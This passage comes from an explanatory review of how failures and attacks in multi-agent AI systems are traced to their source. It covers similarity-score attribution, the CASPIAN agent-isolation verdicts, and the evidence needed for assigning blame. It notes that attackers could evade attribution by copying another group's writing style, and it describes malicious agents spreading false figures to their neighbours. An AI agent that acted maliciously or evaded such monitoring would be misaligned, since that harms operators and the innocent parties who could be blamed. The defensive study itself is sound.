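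Writing style can also point to the wrong person. In a separate test, each simulated attacker used two styles, and many attackers shared each style. The method's AUROC fell to 0.60 on the hardest comparison, which was distinguishing pairs with the same attacker but different styles from pairs with different attackers but the same style. Style alone scored 0.27, well below chance, because it linked different attackers who wrote alike. Tool use alone scored 0.69, so the method would have done better without style in this test. An attacker could exploit this by copying the phrasing of another group or an innocent team.

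Simple disguises had little effect. When the simulated attackers reworded their prompts, varied their timing and shuffled their tool calls together, the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.807. But Park and colleagues did not test fully adaptive attackers, who could see the similarity score and keep adjusting until it dropped. The sessions were also synthetic, with language models playing the attackers. In small tests on two real agent frameworks, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.71.

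### Repair, isolation and responsibility

How accurate attribution has to be depends on how the operator will use it. When the goal is repair, a wrong guess wastes some of an engineer's time, so methods that find the right step in a third to a half of failures are already useful. The engineer can use blame by replacement to test a suspected step before changing the system. The component that failed may still be the wrong one to repair, as the captioning system showed. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review that draws on 164 scholarly works, Jarmak (2026) reports that improvements measured at one layer often do not improve the final result. The engineer therefore has to rerun the whole system after a repair.

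Isolating an agent during an attack requires a faster answer, but the operator can reverse the decision. CASPIAN takes 1.5 to 2.7 turns on average to reach a verdict, and it identifies the wrong origin in 14% to 27% of cases. That error rate may be acceptable if the operator only suspends the agent's access to payments or email for a few minutes. When signed traces implicate both agents on a link, suspending both is safer than choosing one, although this removes half of a four-agent team. Repeated incidents can help show which agent is malicious. If a malicious agent causes trouble with three different neighbours, it appears in all three disputes, while each neighbour appears in only one.

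Holding a person or company responsible requires the strongest evidence, because an error harms someone innocent and may be hard to undo. A language model's verdict is weak evidence, especially when its instructions require it to accuse someone. A similarity score is also weak evidence, and Park and colleagues intend it for sorting cases, not for automatic enforcement. Signed records are much stronger because they can show which agent sent a false figure and which agents only repeated it. An agent's owner can still claim that an outsider hijacked the agent or stole its key, and the signatures alone can't disprove this.
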